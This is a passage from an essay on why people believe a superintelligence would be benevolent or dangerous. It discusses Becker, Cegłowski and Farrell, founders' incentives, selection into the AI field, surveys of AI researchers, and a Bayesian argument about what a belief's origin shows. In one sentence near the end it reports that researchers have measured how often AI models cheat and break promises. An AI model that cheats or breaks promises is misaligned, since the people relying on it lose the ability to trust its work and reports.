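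Torres has also called these movements a secular religion. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as a physicist, criticises many of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), he said that technology billionaires have found a worldview that convinces them their own interests coincide with humanity's. It gives them "moral absolution", he said, and lets them stop worrying about legal and ethical limits and even death. Becker also blames a habit of treating every problem as an engineering problem. He thinks climate change, for example, is mainly a problem of political persuasion, and that a superintelligence could solve it only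 by taking over the world.

Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, told President Obama that many of his students would rather build a general AI than deal with politics and society. "They think machines will just figure it all out for us," he said, in a remark the software developer Maciej Cegłowski quotes in his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*. The remark comes closer than anything in Becker's interview to showing that young engineers trust a future machine to know what is best, but it is one teacher's impression.

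Some of the people Becker describes complain that he examines their psychology instead of their arguments. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Becker's book, Manuel Del Río Rodríguez objected to the suggestion that fear of death drives effective altruists. He also thought Becker should have mentioned how much of their incomes two leading effective altruist philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, give away (up to 50 and 30 percent respectively, by his account). Their giving makes greed a poor explanation for their philosophy, though it does not show that the philosophy is right.

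### What builders stand to gain

Greed is a more plausible explanation for people who sell AI. If a superintelligence were safe by nature, an AI company could avoid the cost of making it safe, governments would have less reason to regulate it, and investors would face one fewer risk. The promise of human-level AI already helps companies sell their products, and the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the term "AGI" as central to their marketing.

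Farrell (2025), reviewing Becker's book in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, applies the explanation only to some people. A founder may struggle to understand a criticism when the next round of funding depends on not understanding it. But ordinary engineers and writers face fewer such temptations, and Farrell thinks the great majority of the community are no more hypocritical than anyone else.

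Financial interest does not explain the belief well, because the people with the most money at stake are mostly not the ones who hold it most firmly. Andreessen, who invests in technology companies, does deny that AI could want to harm us. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who run the companies with perhaps the most to gain, all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky held the belief in its purest form as a teenager, when he had no financial stake in it.

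Gebru and Torres answer that warnings about extinction let companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for harm they are already doing. That may be true of some companies. But if reassurance and alarm both count as signs of self-interest, then self-interest doesn't predict which of them a founder will express.

A more precise version is that founders favour whatever conclusion lets them keep building. Both "superintelligence is harmless" and "superintelligence is dangerous, so careful people like us should build it first" do this. This version fits most of the founders, and evidence could count against it. For example, Amodei's call to slow frontier development would slow his own company too. But his company would lose less ground if its rivals also had to slow down, so his call is only moderate evidence against this version. Self-interest is therefore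 a better explanation of why people who see the danger keep building than of why anyone believes there is no danger.

### Who joins and who leaves

A belief can become common in a profession without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 young programmers expect a superintelligence to be good by nature, and 10 percent of those 200 go into AI research, compared with 4 percent of the other 800. The field then gains 20 believers and 32 others, so believers make up 38 percent of the new researchers, compared with 20 percent of young programmers. If half of the 32 others later leave because they become uneasy about the work, the believers' share of the group rises to 56 percent.

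These figures are invented, but people do leave for such reasons, as Hinton did at Google. But worry also brings people into the field. According to Farrell, the founders of OpenAI were rationalists and longtermists who thought the Singularity was near and someone had to act, and some of them later left to found Anthropic, which was supposed to take the risks more seriously. The field therefore seems to attract people who expect AI to be enormously important, whether hopeful or afraid.

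Several recent surveys give some idea of what AI researchers believe. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the views of American AI experts with those of the public, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked mostly academic researchers about the future of their field, and Severin Field asked a smaller group of experts about safety.

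| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 published AI researchers | 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones |
| Grace and colleagues | The same researchers | 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field |
| Pew | 1,013 American AI experts | 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public |
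| AAAI | 475 people, mostly researchers | 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI |
| Field | 111 AI experts | 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

These results don't show how many researchers think that a superintelligence would be good *because* it is intelligent. The 68 percent in Grace's survey include anyone who expects engineers to succeed in making it good. Of those optimists, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The best indirect evidence is that more than half of the researchers considered alignment a very important problem, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected intelligence to solve it. The belief may therefore be less common among researchers than its prominence in books and interviews suggests, but the surveys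 don't show how much less.

Selection could explain the gap that Pew found between experts and the public, but so could experts knowing more about AI or having jobs that make them optimistic. To separate these causes, researchers would have to question people before they entered the field and again several years later, including those who had left. The AAAI survey is limited because its respondents judged whether AGI was coming, not whether it would be benevolent. They also answered before the rapid advances of 2026.

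### Fear flatters clever people too

In his talk, Cegłowski attacked people who fear superintelligence, especially those Bostrom had persuaded. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in strange robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour you can find nothing wrong with their case. You have to judge it by its arguments if you take what he calls the inside view, but if you take the outside view, you notice that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult.

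Cegłowski thinks alarm about AI looks suspect when judged by its appeal to believers rather than by its arguments. In his account, a twenty-year-old programmer can believe that the happiness of trillions of future beings depends on his work. Atheists get a God they can build themselves, who will be benevolent if they write the code correctly and a devil if they don't. Cegłowski counts four ways in which the belief offers immortality, including medical nanotechnology and simulations of the dead. Believers also get to follow a long chain of reasoning to an outlandish conclusion, which clever people enjoy and do well.

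Most of this also applies to people who expect a benevolent machine, but they are flattered differently. They can believe that intelligence, the quality they have most of, is the source of everything good, while people who fear the machine can believe that everyone's survival depends on a few people as clever as they are. Cegłowski complains that the technology industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman, a role that requires a villain to fight.

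Cegłowski also argues on the inside view. He doubts that a complex mind would devote itself to paperclips, because complex minds are likely to have complex motives. He says the most intelligent person he ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. The roommate is a counterexample both to the idea that every intelligent mind seeks power and to the idea that every intelligent mind sets out to help others. Cegłowski also said that AI risk, like string theory, was fun to think about but couldn't be tested by experiment. That was a reasonable complaint in 2016, but researchers have since measured how often AI models cheat and break promises.

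The outside view is most useful to people who know they can't judge the arguments. Cegłowski says he is one of them. He used to listen to late-night radio programmes about conspiracies while driving home through the forests of Vermont, and sometimes stopped under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. But the outside view can't help such people choose between the hopeful and the fearful, because both groups are clever people with an astonishing story about a godlike machine. Rejecting both stories also appeals, because the listener can feel like the one sensible person the geniuses didn't fool.

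### What the origin of a belief can tell us

Cegłowski begins his talk with a case in which people's motives made no difference to whether they were right. Before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse:

N14 + N14 → Mg24 + α + 17.7 MeV

The danger was that the energy from each reaction would set off more reactions. The physicists calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and the test went ahead. They had worked on the bomb for years during a war, so a critic could easily have attributed their confidence to ambition or patriotism. But they were right because their calculation was correct, and their motives had no bearing on whether it was.

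Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence. People therefore rely more on what experts think, and here the origin of a belief does matter. Suppose you give the claim that superintelligence will be good by nature a 10 percent chance. You then learn that a brilliant engineer believes it. If you think that such a person would believe it 60 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, your estimate should rise:

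(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

Now suppose you discover that the belief flatters engineers so much that 60 percent of them would hold it whether or not it was true:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.1

The engineer's opinion no longer counts as evidence, so your estimate returns to 10 percent. The same applies to an engineer who fears superintelligence because the fear makes him feel important. Discovering either motive is no reason to go below 10 percent. For that, you would need evidence about machines or a flaw in the argument itself.
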